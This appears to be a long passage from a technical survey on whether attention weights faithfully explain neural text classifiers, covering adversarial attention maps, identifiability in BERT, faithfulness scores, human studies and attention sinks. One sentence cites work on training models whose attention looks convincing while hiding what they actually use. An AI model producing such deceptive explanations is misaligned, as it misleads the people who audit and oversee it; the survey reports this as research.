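For many of the real texts, the search got close to the ceiling of 0.69. In the review with "waste", the alternative map put the weight on "was", and the probability of "positive" stayed at 0.01. The search was only slightly less successful where the original map had a single dominant word. Diabetes was again the exception, because the search found only similar maps when the model had predicted the disease. It found very different ones when the model hadn't.

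### Why the alternatives exist

The classifier with one attention layer gives each word in the text a weight, but a two-class prediction depends on a single score. Alternative weights must add up to 1, and the weighted pushes must add up to the original score $S$. With $T$ words, these two equations leave $T-2$ directions in which the weights can move without changing the score. A film review of average length has 179 words, which leaves 177 directions. Every softmax weight is above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions also keeps the weights positive.

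This count guarantees that alternatives exist but not that they look very different. Very different ones are easy to construct, however, if two words with little original weight have pushes $a$ and $b$ on opposite sides of $S$. Giving the first word the weight

$$\frac{S-b}{a-b}$$

and the other word the rest reproduces $S$ exactly. In the example, "film" pushes by +0.20 and "awful" by −3.00, and (−0.545 + 3.00)/3.20 is 0.767. The construction fails if every lightly weighted word lies on the same side of $S$. That would explain the diabetes result, if hardly any word apart from the few telling ones pushes strongly enough towards the diagnosis.

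Attention weights can vary even more when the prediction is confident. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6, but with a tolerance of 0.01, any score below about −3.9 is close enough. All the weight can then go to a single hidden state that pushes the score strongly negative. The hidden state at "was" may well do this, because a recurrent encoder spreads evidence across the text.

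Two very different attention maps can still give the most important word about the same weight. In the three-word review, every set of weights that reproduces the score gives "awful" between 0.195 and 0.233, and only the split of the rest between "the" and "film" is free. If the review had contained another word as negative as "awful", the weight could have moved from one to the other. JSD measures how far apart two maps are but doesn't distinguish these cases, so a high value doesn't by itself show that weight can move away from the most important word.

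### Long inputs in transformers

Jain and Wallace required only the final prediction to stay the same. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that different weights can leave an attention head's entire output unchanged, so nothing later in the network changes either. The paper calls attention weights identifiable if they can be worked out from the head's output, and showed that this is generally impossible for long inputs.

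At any one position, a head adds up one vector per input token (a word or part of a word), each multiplied by its attention weight. Let $n$ be the number of tokens and $M$ the matrix whose rows are these vectors. All of them come from value vectors with $d$ components, so at most $d$ of the rows are independent, however long the input. A change $\delta$ in the weights, written as a row of $n$ numbers, leaves the output alone and keeps the sum of the weights at 1 if

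$$\delta M = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

These conditions give at most $d+1$ independent equations in $n$ unknowns. If $n$ is larger than $d+1$, the changes that satisfy them form a space with at least $n-d-1$ dimensions. In BERT, which Brunner and colleagues studied, $d$ is 64, so the space has at least 63 dimensions for an input of 128 tokens and at least 447 for one of 512.

The weights must also stay non-negative, which limits how far they can move. The largest permitted multiple of $\delta$ is the smallest value of $\alpha_j/|\delta_j|$ among the tokens whose weight falls. If $\delta$ lowers the weight of a token that has almost none, the weights can hardly move. The theorem thus guarantees infinitely many alternatives, but they may all be close to the original.

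It also treats the weights as free to take any value, whereas a transformer computes them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the dimension of the key vectors therefore matters too. With given keys, a low-dimensional query vector can't produce every possible set of weights over a long input, which rules out some of the alternatives that are possible in theory.

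One response to non-uniqueness is to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. Brunner and colleagues subtract from each row of weights its projection onto the space of changes for which $\delta M = 0$, and call the remainder effective attention. On Wikipedia passages, effective and raw attention were identical for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and became less correlated as inputs grew longer. In the middle layers of BERT, raw attention had a peak on the marker between sentences that effective attention lacked. However, effective attention can be negative and need not add up to 1.

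In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) object that people can't easily interpret such numbers. Their "efficient attention" removes only changes that also leave the sum of the weights unchanged, so the result still adds up to 1. The table shows both methods applied to the three-word review, with the sentiment score as the output. All four rows give a score of −0.545.

| Weights | the | film | awful | Sum |
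|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 1 |
| Alternative without "the" | 0 | 0.767 | 0.233 | 1 |
| Effective attention | −0.003 | −0.012 | 0.181 | 0.166 |
| Efficient attention | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.215 | 1 |

Effective attention ranks "awful" first, and efficient attention ranks it last. In an example this small, effective attention is just a rescaled list of the pushes, but the contrast illustrates a doubt that Brunner and colleagues had already raised. They considered a version close to efficient attention and thought it was unclear how to interpret the weights, because the extra condition makes it harder to separate what affects the output from what doesn't.

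Naim and Asher also offer a proof that efficient attention is never negative, but the proof fails on simple cases. For three words with pushes of 0, 1 and 6 and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, efficient attention is 0.56, 0.46 and −0.02. In their experiments, pairs of original and adversarial weights with the same prediction had the same efficient attention up to rounding, and substituting different efficient weights changed the prediction. The agreement is weak evidence for the method, because any two sets of weights that give the same output from the same vectors must have the same efficient attention, whether or not it explains anything.

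### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter weren't surprised that the search found different weights that gave the same prediction. It could adjust 179 weights to match one score, and it was run separately for each text, which they thought gave it an implausible amount of freedom. They also had two objections of principle.

One objection is that trained parameters compute the attention weights, and the rest of the network learned to work with those parameters. Jain and Wallace replaced the computed weights with their own and never produced a trained network that would compute the replacements. They had partly conceded this point, noting that their alternatives might be unlikely given the attention layer's parameters. Ju and colleagues (2021), whose critique Bibal and colleagues summarise, went further and argued that a network with manipulated weights no longer counts as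 a trained model, and that the manipulation is therefore meaningless.

Replacing the attention weights is informative even though it puts a network into states that it wouldn't reach by itself. Erasure does this too, and it is still a useful way to find out what the output depends on. Replacing the weights shows that the output layer would have given the same answer with different weights, but not that the network as a whole might have produced those weights.

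Grimsley and colleagues (2020) started from nearly the same premise but reached the opposite conclusion. According to Bibal and colleagues, Grimsley's team argued that attention weights alone can't causally explain what a model does, because one can't isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the model's other components.

The other objection is that people offer attention as *an* explanation, not the only one. A review may be negative for several reasons, and a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this, and replied that a model with several good reasons should highlight them all. Later, in a blog exchange, Jain agreed that there can be several valid causes but asked whether attention reveals which one the model used. He and Wiegreffe recalled the exchange in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023).

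Alternative attention weights that give the same prediction challenge the claim that the model relied on the highlighted words rather than others, which is what heatmaps usually suggest. They don't challenge the weaker claim that the highlighted hidden states were enough for the prediction, because other hidden states can be enough too. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the demand for a unique explanation is well defined for someone who wants to understand how a model as a whole turns inputs into outputs, so they designed four tests of their own, using Jain and Wallace's recurrent classifier.

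### Whether the task needs learned weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the model needed its attention weights. They trained the same network with equal weights on all hidden states and compared the two versions' F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
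|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Single sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On AG News, where the task is to tell business news from world news, learning the attention weights raised the F1 score by only 0.004 over uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped AG News and the sports task from their remaining tests. They kept SST, a movie-review sentiment task, as a borderline case.

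This is a fair criticism of the choice of datasets, because replacing the weights is unsurprisingly harmless where equal weights work nearly as well. But the heatmaps for those tasks are still misleading as explanations. Someone who reads an attention map from the AG News model as an explanation of its predictions is mistaken, and wouldn't know it without running this test.

### How much the weights vary between training runs

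To judge whether an alternative attention map is unusually different, we need to know how much maps vary between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained each model eight times, changing only the random initial parameters, and measured the JSD between the new attention weights and the originals. On SST the weights changed surprisingly little. On diabetes they varied widely for patients without the disease, which makes the very different maps that Jain and Wallace found for this group less impressive.

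The same result also counts against attention as an explanation. If two training runs give equally good models with quite different maps, the map a reader sees depends partly on chance. Jain and Wiegreffe later acknowledged this reading, listing high variance between runs as one possible reason not to treat the weights as faithful explanations. However, the two models might actually work differently, in which case each map could accurately describe its own model.

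### Training a whole model to attend differently

To meet their own objection about free-standing weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network, the adversary, to imitate the predictions of the original network while computing different attention weights. For each text, with subscript $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original network, they minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

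Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of $\alpha_{a,t}\ln(\alpha_{a,t}/\alpha_{b,t})$ over the words, which grows as the adversary's weights move away from the original ones. The number $\lambda$ sets how much a difference in weights counts relative to a difference in predictions. Because the adversary uses the same parameters for every text, its attention weights can't be optimized for each text separately.

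Training adversaries with different values of $\lambda$ made it possible to plot the change in predictions against the change in weights. The weights are easy to manipulate if predictions stay almost the same until the weights are very different, but not if predictions get worse as soon as the weights change. For each dataset, the table shows an adversary with moderately different weights and the one whose weights differed most, with figures averaged over the test texts.

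| Dataset | JSD, moderate | TVD | F1 | JSD, largest | TVD | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 | 0.693 | 0.067 | 0.645 |
| Anaemia | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.942 | 0.693 | 0.086 | 0.872 |
| SST | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.823 | 0.653 | 0.047 | 0.811 |
| IMDB | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |

The moderate adversaries classify about as well as the original models. Their predictions are also nearly as close to the originals as those of networks that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained only to imitate the original predictions, with $\lambda$ set to zero. The imitation networks had a TVD of 0.012 on diabetes, 0.008 on anaemia, 0.032 on SST and 0.011 on IMDB. So the weights could change substantially, and on SST almost without limit, with very little effect on the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that most of the curves support the view that attention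 weights are easy to manipulate.

They also found that the separate searches had greatly exaggerated the effect. At the same TVD, Jain and Wallace's weights were much further from the original than those of any trained adversary. In the review fragment "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still had several words above 0.1. For patients whom the model had to recognise as diabetic, predictions got worse almost as soon as the weights changed, which fits the exception Jain and Wallace had reported.

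The result is limited evidence for either side, because the adversary has its own encoder as well as its own attention weights and may have moved the relevant information into different hidden states. Each set of weights could then correctly describe its own model. Treating the two sets as competing explanations assumes that models with the same predictions reach them in the same way, which is one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg found unreliable.

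### Reusing the weights in a word-by-word model

Wiegreffe and Pinter last tested whether the learned weights pick out useful words. They made the simpler word-by-word network mentioned earlier use the trained LSTM's weights during both training and testing. For comparison, they also ran it with equal weights, with weights it learned itself, and with the weights of a trained adversary. The table shows the F1 scores.

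| Weights imposed | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the LSTM's weights beat both equal weights and weights that the simple network learned for itself. On diabetes, the simple network with the LSTM's weights even outperformed the full LSTM with equal weights (0.753 against 0.706). The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB, and anaemia was the only dataset where they did as well as the LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the adversary's weights staying closer to the original weights on anaemia than on the other datasets.

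These figures are good evidence that learned weights aren't arbitrary. They are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because they show that the highlighted words are useful to a different model, not that the LSTM used them in the same way. The LSTM had also processed the whole text before it set the weights, so the pattern of weights may itself carry information about the label. Bibal and colleagues describe a related effect that Bai and colleagues (2021) found. If one adds the same meaningless tokens to every document, a model may learn to use one of them as a sign of the positive class and another as a sign of the negative class.

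### A faithfulness score based on the adversary

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned the trained adversary into a single score, which they call AtteFa. Wiegreffe and Pinter had to train many adversaries because KL has no upper limit, so the result depends heavily on $\lambda$. Amini and Kosseim replaced KL with JSD, rescaled JSD and TVD so that both run from 0 to 1, and trained one adversary that gives them equal importance. The score is the ratio of the two rescaled distances, capped at 1:

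$$\mathrm{AtteFa}=\min\left(\frac{\mathrm{TVD}/0.5}{\mathrm{JSD}/0.693},\,1\right)$$

A score near 0 means that the adversary matched the predictions with very different weights, while a high score means that it could not change the weights much without also changing the predictions.

They checked the score on artificial reviews of 50 to 100 words, in which some words expressed sentiment and every other word was "something". With one sentiment word per review, the score was 0.82 for an encoder that handles each word separately. It fell to about 0.50 with five sentiment words and to almost 0 when at least three quarters of the words expressed sentiment. This makes sense, since weight can move between words that carry the same information without changing the prediction.

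With an LSTM encoder, the score was only 0.03 even for reviews with a single sentiment word. On real datasets, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.12 for the LSTM and from 0.19 to 0.44 for the word-by-word encoder. This difference is consistent with the encoder's effect on the correlation and erasure results.

The low score on one-word reviews also shows a weakness of the measure. An adversarial LSTM can copy the sentiment into the hidden state of one of the "something" tokens and attend to that token, even if the original model attends to the sentiment word and uses it exactly as the heatmap suggests. A low score therefore shows that another model could attend differently, but not that the original heatmap is wrong.

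Amini and Kosseim mention further limits. The method covers only two-class tasks and a single attention head. With several heads, an adversary could merely swap what two heads do, and the score would count that as different attention. Some of the variation also depends on how well the original model learned its task.

### What the two sides came to agree on

Both sides qualified their claims. Jain and Wallace limited their conclusions mainly to recurrent encoders and a few kinds of attention, and allowed that a model might be acceptable if it reports a sufficient reason, though not every reason. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial weights exist for LSTM classifiers on some tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a plain-language summary, Wiegreffe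 and Pinter (2020) maintained that very different weights with the same prediction are less common than others had claimed, and advised researchers to test each model and task separately.

By 2023 little of the dispute was left. Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that both search methods had found adversarial weights, with varying success, and that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They also agreed that there is no ground truth for checking faithfulness, so researchers have to justify the properties they test. This position seems right. The adversarial weights refute the assumption that only one attention map can produce a given prediction, but the evidence from 2019 doesn't establish how often the original map is misleading.

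### Asking people instead

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in part that some people want plausible explanations, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether other attention weights give the same prediction. Only studies with people can test plausibility, and Jain and Wallace had run none. To show how plausibility differs from faithfulness, Wiegreffe and Pinter describe a system that predicts rain because it has learned that the god of thunder is angry. That explanation would be faithful to how the system works but quite implausible, and the system's designers would badly need to know it.

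Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether heatmaps help people understand an image classifier. They recruited 180 people without a background in the field and showed them how the classifier labelled photographs of birds. One group saw only the predictions, and each of eight other groups also saw explanations from a different method. Participants then judged which images the classifier would label correctly.

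Five of the methods produced heatmaps, and none of the five helped participants significantly compared with no explanation. Two other kinds of explanation did help. One measured how much a concept such as stripes contributed to a label, and the other described how an image would have to change to receive a different label. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness, and the three methods without heatmaps between 6.1 and 7.4. In another experiment, participants rated the reliability of three classifiers of differing strength on images that all three had labelled correctly. The heatmaps didn't help them tell which classifiers were more reliable.

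Despite its title, the study didn't test attention weights. Its main classifier, VGG-16, is a convolutional network without an attention layer, and the heatmaps came from methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to locate important image regions. The results give some reason to doubt that heatmaps, however they are produced, help ordinary users much, at least with images.

Studies that did use attention weights have been more favourable, though their questions were easier. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues had people judge, for 200 texts, whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. The judges agreed closely, but this doesn't show how often they thought the words relevant. Sen and colleagues (2020) asked people to highlight the important words themselves and found that a recurrent model's attention weights matched their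 choices fairly well, especially where people agreed with one another.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that developers can train models whose attention weights look convincing but don't reflect what the models use.

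## Why a large weight can go with a small influence

Attention weights can mislead even when nobody has trained the network to deceive. A heatmap shows each weight over a word, but the network multiplies that weight by a vector, which may contain little information about the word, be too short to matter, or count against the output. A word may also get a large weight only because the weights must add up to 1. In some models, the pattern of weights itself encodes the answer, regardless of what the highlighted words mean.

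### Hidden states that contain other words

In a transformer, every layer after the first computes attention over vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Brunner and colleagues measured how much of each token remains after this mixing in BERT, which has 12 layers, using 408 short texts averaging 58 tokens.

They first checked whether a hidden state still identifies its own token. For each layer, they trained a linear map from hidden states back to input vectors, then found the input vector in the same text that was nearest to the map's output. Even at the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time.

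Next they measured how strongly each input token affects each hidden state. If $x_i$ is the input vector of token $i$ and $e_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$ in some layer, the contribution of token $i$ is its share of the total gradient:

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

A token's median contribution to the hidden state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the first three layers, a token was always the largest contributor to its own hidden state. In the last two layers, another token contributed more in 30% of cases. Much of the remaining contribution came from nearby tokens.

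These results are compatible because a hidden state can keep a recognisable trace of its token while depending mostly on other tokens. The words on a heatmap are therefore reasonable labels for the positions, but a large weight in a late layer is mostly a weight on the surrounding text. The exact percentages deserve some caution because gradients measure sensitivity to small changes, not how much information a vector contains.

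Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, studied the same problem in LSTM classifiers. If every hidden state has absorbed roughly the same summary of the text, the weighted sum comes out much the same whatever the weights are. They measured the similarity of the hidden states by conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all of them:

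$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\!\left(h_t,\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} h_s\right)$$

A conicity of 1 means that all the states point in the same direction. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 on the datasets tested, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

Attention weights can still matter when conicity is high. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, but an output layer that uses only the second component would receive +1 from one and −1 from the other. However, Mohankumar and colleagues also shuffled the weights of their ordinary LSTMs and found little change in the output on several datasets, so similar states probably did make the weights unimportant there.

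They tried two fixes. The Orthogonal LSTM removes the part of each new hidden state that points in the same direction as the sum of the earlier states. The Diversity LSTM keeps the usual design but adds a penalty for conicity to the training objective. The table shows the penalty's effect. The last column gives the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients, which is less affected by how unimportant words are ranked than Kendall's tau is.

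| Dataset | Accuracy (%), ordinary → Diversity | Conicity | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 89.5 → 88.5 | 0.69 → 0.08 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6 → 95.4 | 0.53 → 0.06 | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Amazon reviews | 93.7 → 92.9 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.43 → 0.77 |
| Paraphrased questions (Quora) | 78.7 → 78.4 | 0.59 → 0.04 | 0.19 → 0.58 |
| Inference between sentences | 78.2 → 77.0 | 0.56 → 0.12 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
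| Questions on CNN articles | 63.1 → 58.2 | 0.45 → 0.06 | 0.58 → 0.75 |

The share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp, where punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens, and from 34.0% to 13.8% on Amazon. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate network to pick out a small set of words that was enough to make the prediction. On IMDB, the share of attention on these words rose from 47% to 76%, although the sets were smaller than before. Shuffling the weights now changed the output considerably.

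Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps from the two models and preferred the Diversity LSTM's in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset. Their preference is evidence only of plausibility. The other measures are better evidence of faithfulness, and they improved with little loss of accuracy except on the CNN questions. The Orthogonal LSTM's accuracy on those questions fell even further, to 54.3%, but its accuracy on the bAbI task with two supporting facts rose from 40.1% to 56.1%.

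Making hidden states different from one another doesn't ensure that each one represents its own word. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, addressed that link directly. They suspected that a classifier discards most of what it reads because nothing in its training rewards it for remembering individual words. One of their remedies, tying, penalises the distance between each hidden state $h_t$ and its word vector $e_t$:

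$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

Here $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another remedy is to hide 15% of the words at random and train the network to predict them from the context while it learns to classify. A simpler remedy is to append the word vector to the hidden state.

Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the attention weights after training and recorded the fall in F1. The table shows the results for additive attention, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

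| Dataset | Ordinary: F1, fall | Tying: F1, fall | Masked words: F1, fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences (SST) | 84.2, −5.0 | 83.5, −18.0 | 82.8, −15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9, −3.9 | 95.0, −14.6 | 95.2, −6.6 |
| Hockey or baseball | 90.9, −14.1 | 91.4, −43.2 | 91.5, −66.0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 88.3, −13.4 | 87.1, −43.3 | 87.5, −26.5 |
| Anaemia | 92.4, −22.4 | 91.3, −27.6 | 89.7, −37.7 |

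Both remedies made the predictions depend much more on the weights and kept F1 scores within three points of the original. Appending the word vector made little difference on SST, perhaps because the output layer does not have to use the extra components.

Tutek and Šnajder also calculated the prediction that each hidden state would give if it had all the weight. On AG News, the average probability of the correct class was 0.89 in the ordinary network and 0.62 with tying. Almost any hidden state in the ordinary network was enough to produce the prediction by itself, even one at the position of an irrelevant word, which explains why moving the weights around had so little effect. With tying, the predictions from states at neutral words stayed close to 0.5.

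Even if a model depends more on its attention weights, that doesn't prove that the highlighted words are the right ones. Tutek and Šnajder called their methods far from foolproof and wanted datasets in which people had marked the decisive words. The benefit may also shrink in deeper networks. On IMDB with tying, shuffling the weights lowered performance by 43 points with one LSTM layer but only 21 with three.

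### Short vectors and missing signs

Even if every hidden state contained only its own word, the attention weight would be just one of the factors multiplied to give a word's contribution. In the three-word review "the film awful", the words contribute +0.035, +0.020 and −0.600 to the sentiment score. "The" has 70% of the weight but accounts for about 5% of the total contribution, ignoring signs, while "awful" accounts for 92%.

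Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, applied this reasoning to transformers. The output of an attention head at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $f$ combines the value matrix, its constant term $b^V$ and the head's part of the output matrix. Instead of reading $\alpha_{ij}$ alone, they measured the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.

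Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that many heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contributed little, because their vectors $f(x)$ tended to be short when their weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator. For ordinary words it was −0.06, so weight and length were nearly unrelated.

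BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights can't show. The rarer a word was in the training data, the longer its vector (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06).

Translation allows a better test because people can mark which words correspond. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and linked each English word either to the German word with the largest weight or to the one with the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the alignment error rate, which is zero for a perfect match with the human links, was 29.8 for the weights and 25.0 for the lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5 and 60.4, respectively. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0.

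These figures come from linking German words to the English word that the decoder had just read. When Kobayashi and colleagues instead linked them to the word it was about to write, as translation heatmaps usually do, the best error rates rose to 47.7 for weights and 41.4 for lengths. Early layers mostly attended to the German source of the word just read, and later layers to the source of the word about to be written. A heatmap from an early layer can therefore be off by one word.

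The length of a vector is a better guide than the weight alone, but it leaves out direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector can point in a direction that has no effect on the rest of the network. Like the weights, lengths have no sign.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters. They removed the input with the largest importance score and checked the model's confidence in its original answer. They counted a violation if the score was positive but confidence rose. The three-word review is a violation because removing "the" makes the model more confident that the review is negative.

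The table gives the share of violations on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA). "Gradient" means the gradient of the prediction with respect to the attention weight.

| Importance score | Yelp | AG News | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
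| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

For the one-layer classifier, a short calculation shows why the full product does so well. If one treats the weights as free variables, the gradient of the prediction $\hat y$ with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $\hat y(1-\hat y)\,\theta \cdot h_t$. Multiplying by the weight gives

$$\alpha_t \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \alpha_t} = \hat y(1-\hat y)\;\alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

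The product of a word's attention weight and its gradient equals the word's contribution to the score, times a factor that is the same for every word. It restores the size and sign that the heatmap omits, which probably explains why it beat the plain weights in Serrano and Smith's removal tests. In deeper networks, though, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and Liu and colleagues found that violations of their test became more common as they added layers. On two models that answer questions about images, multiplying the weights by the lengths of the vectors gave scores that violated the test about 40% of the time, much like the weights alone.

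The test is somewhat strict, because removing a word that mildly supports the answer can raise confidence. The word's weight shifts to the other words, which may support the answer more strongly. If "the" had a push of −0.10 instead of +0.05, for example, it would support the negative verdict, but removing it would still make the review look more negative. Some of the violations may be of this kind. Even so, a violation rate of a quarter or more is too high to assume that the word with the largest weight is a reason for the answer.

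### Heads with nothing to fetch

In many large language models, most attention heads give their largest weight to the first token, whatever the text is about. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that 98% of heads do this in LLaMA and other widely used models. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The first token is often a marker that opens every text. In BERT the sinks are mostly separators and punctuation, and in image models they are patches of plain background.

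Sinks arise because many heads are specialised. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives two examples from earlier work. One head in Gemma 7B activates at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Another, in Llama 2-7B, spreads its attention in varied patterns over computer code but puts it on the first token in Wikipedia text.

When an attention head has nothing useful to add to a position's vector, its output should ideally be zero. The softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so they can't all be zero. The output can still be close to zero if nearly all the weight goes to a token whose value vector is almost zero. That token gets a large weight because its content has so little effect. Suppose ordinary tokens have value vectors of length 1 and the first token has one of length 0.02. If the first token gets a weight of 0.95, the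 output has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1, or 0.069.

This account predicts that sink tokens have small value vectors, and Su and colleagues cite studies that found such vectors in BERT, Llama, OLMo and image transformers. It also fits what Kobayashi and colleagues measured for BERT's separator token, where small vector lengths offset large attention weights.

Ran-Milo proved that softmax attention sometimes has no alternative. In his task, a model reads a sequence that contains one trigger token. At the trigger it must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the opening marker, and everywhere else it must output zero. The theorem covers models with a single attention layer. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if the model's worst error is low enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the weight on the first token satisfies

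$$\alpha_{i,1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

at every position $i$ other than the trigger and the first token itself, where the claim is trivial.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the model puts a substantial weight on ordinary tokens at positions where it must output zero. The value matrix must then shrink those tokens almost to nothing. But the model uses the same matrix at the trigger, where it must preserve the tokens' content to average them. The matrix can't do both, so the weight has to go to the first token, which has no content to pass on. The result is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at some position.

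Ran-Milo also built a model that solves the task perfectly without a sink. It replaces the softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to 1. In his experiments, trained softmax models formed strong sinks and trained ReLU models formed none. This is strong evidence that requiring the weights to add up to 1 causes sinks in tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show that every sink in a large model has the same cause.

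The sink is usually the first token, which the fixed total doesn't explain. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that, in models that work from left to right, every later position can attend to the first token, while the first token can attend only to itself, so attention never mixes other words into it. That makes it a stable place to put unwanted weight. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the sink's position to a difference in variance. Combining many value vectors tends to average out their differences, but the first position has only its own, so its vector stands out. A few very active neurons then amplify the difference. Li and colleagues created sinks at other positions by changing which tokens a position could attend to, or by increasing the variance of chosen tokens. Their account complements Ran-Milo's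 explanation of why a head needs a sink by explaining where the sink forms.

A sink's influence may be small, but the network can still depend on it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes earlier research in which dropping the first few tokens from a language model's memory during a long text sharply raised its prediction error. Keeping just four of those tokens prevented this. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so removing a token with a weight of 0.95 multiplies all the other weights by 20, and a head that had been adding almost nothing then adds a great deal. An erasure test would therefore rank the first token as highly important, even though it may carry no information about the text.

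Su and colleagues also describe evidence that sinks act as a constant. In the models studied, the sink tokens add nearly the same thing to the output at every position and for every text. When researchers gave GPT-2 a trainable constant for this purpose, the sink disappeared. A constant can be essential to the network, but it can't explain why two texts led to different outputs.

Several newer designs let a head do nothing without a sink. The smallest change adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

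$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{1 + \sum_s \exp(e_s)}$$

If all the scores are very negative, all the weights are now close to zero. According to Su and colleagues, this reduced the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%. Another replacement, Softpick, eliminated sinks in models with 340 million parameters. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters when each weight came from a sigmoid, which turns a score into a number between 0 and 1 regardless of the other scores.

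Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept the softmax and added a gate after it. If $Y$ is a head's output and $X$ holds the vectors entering the layer, the new output is

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

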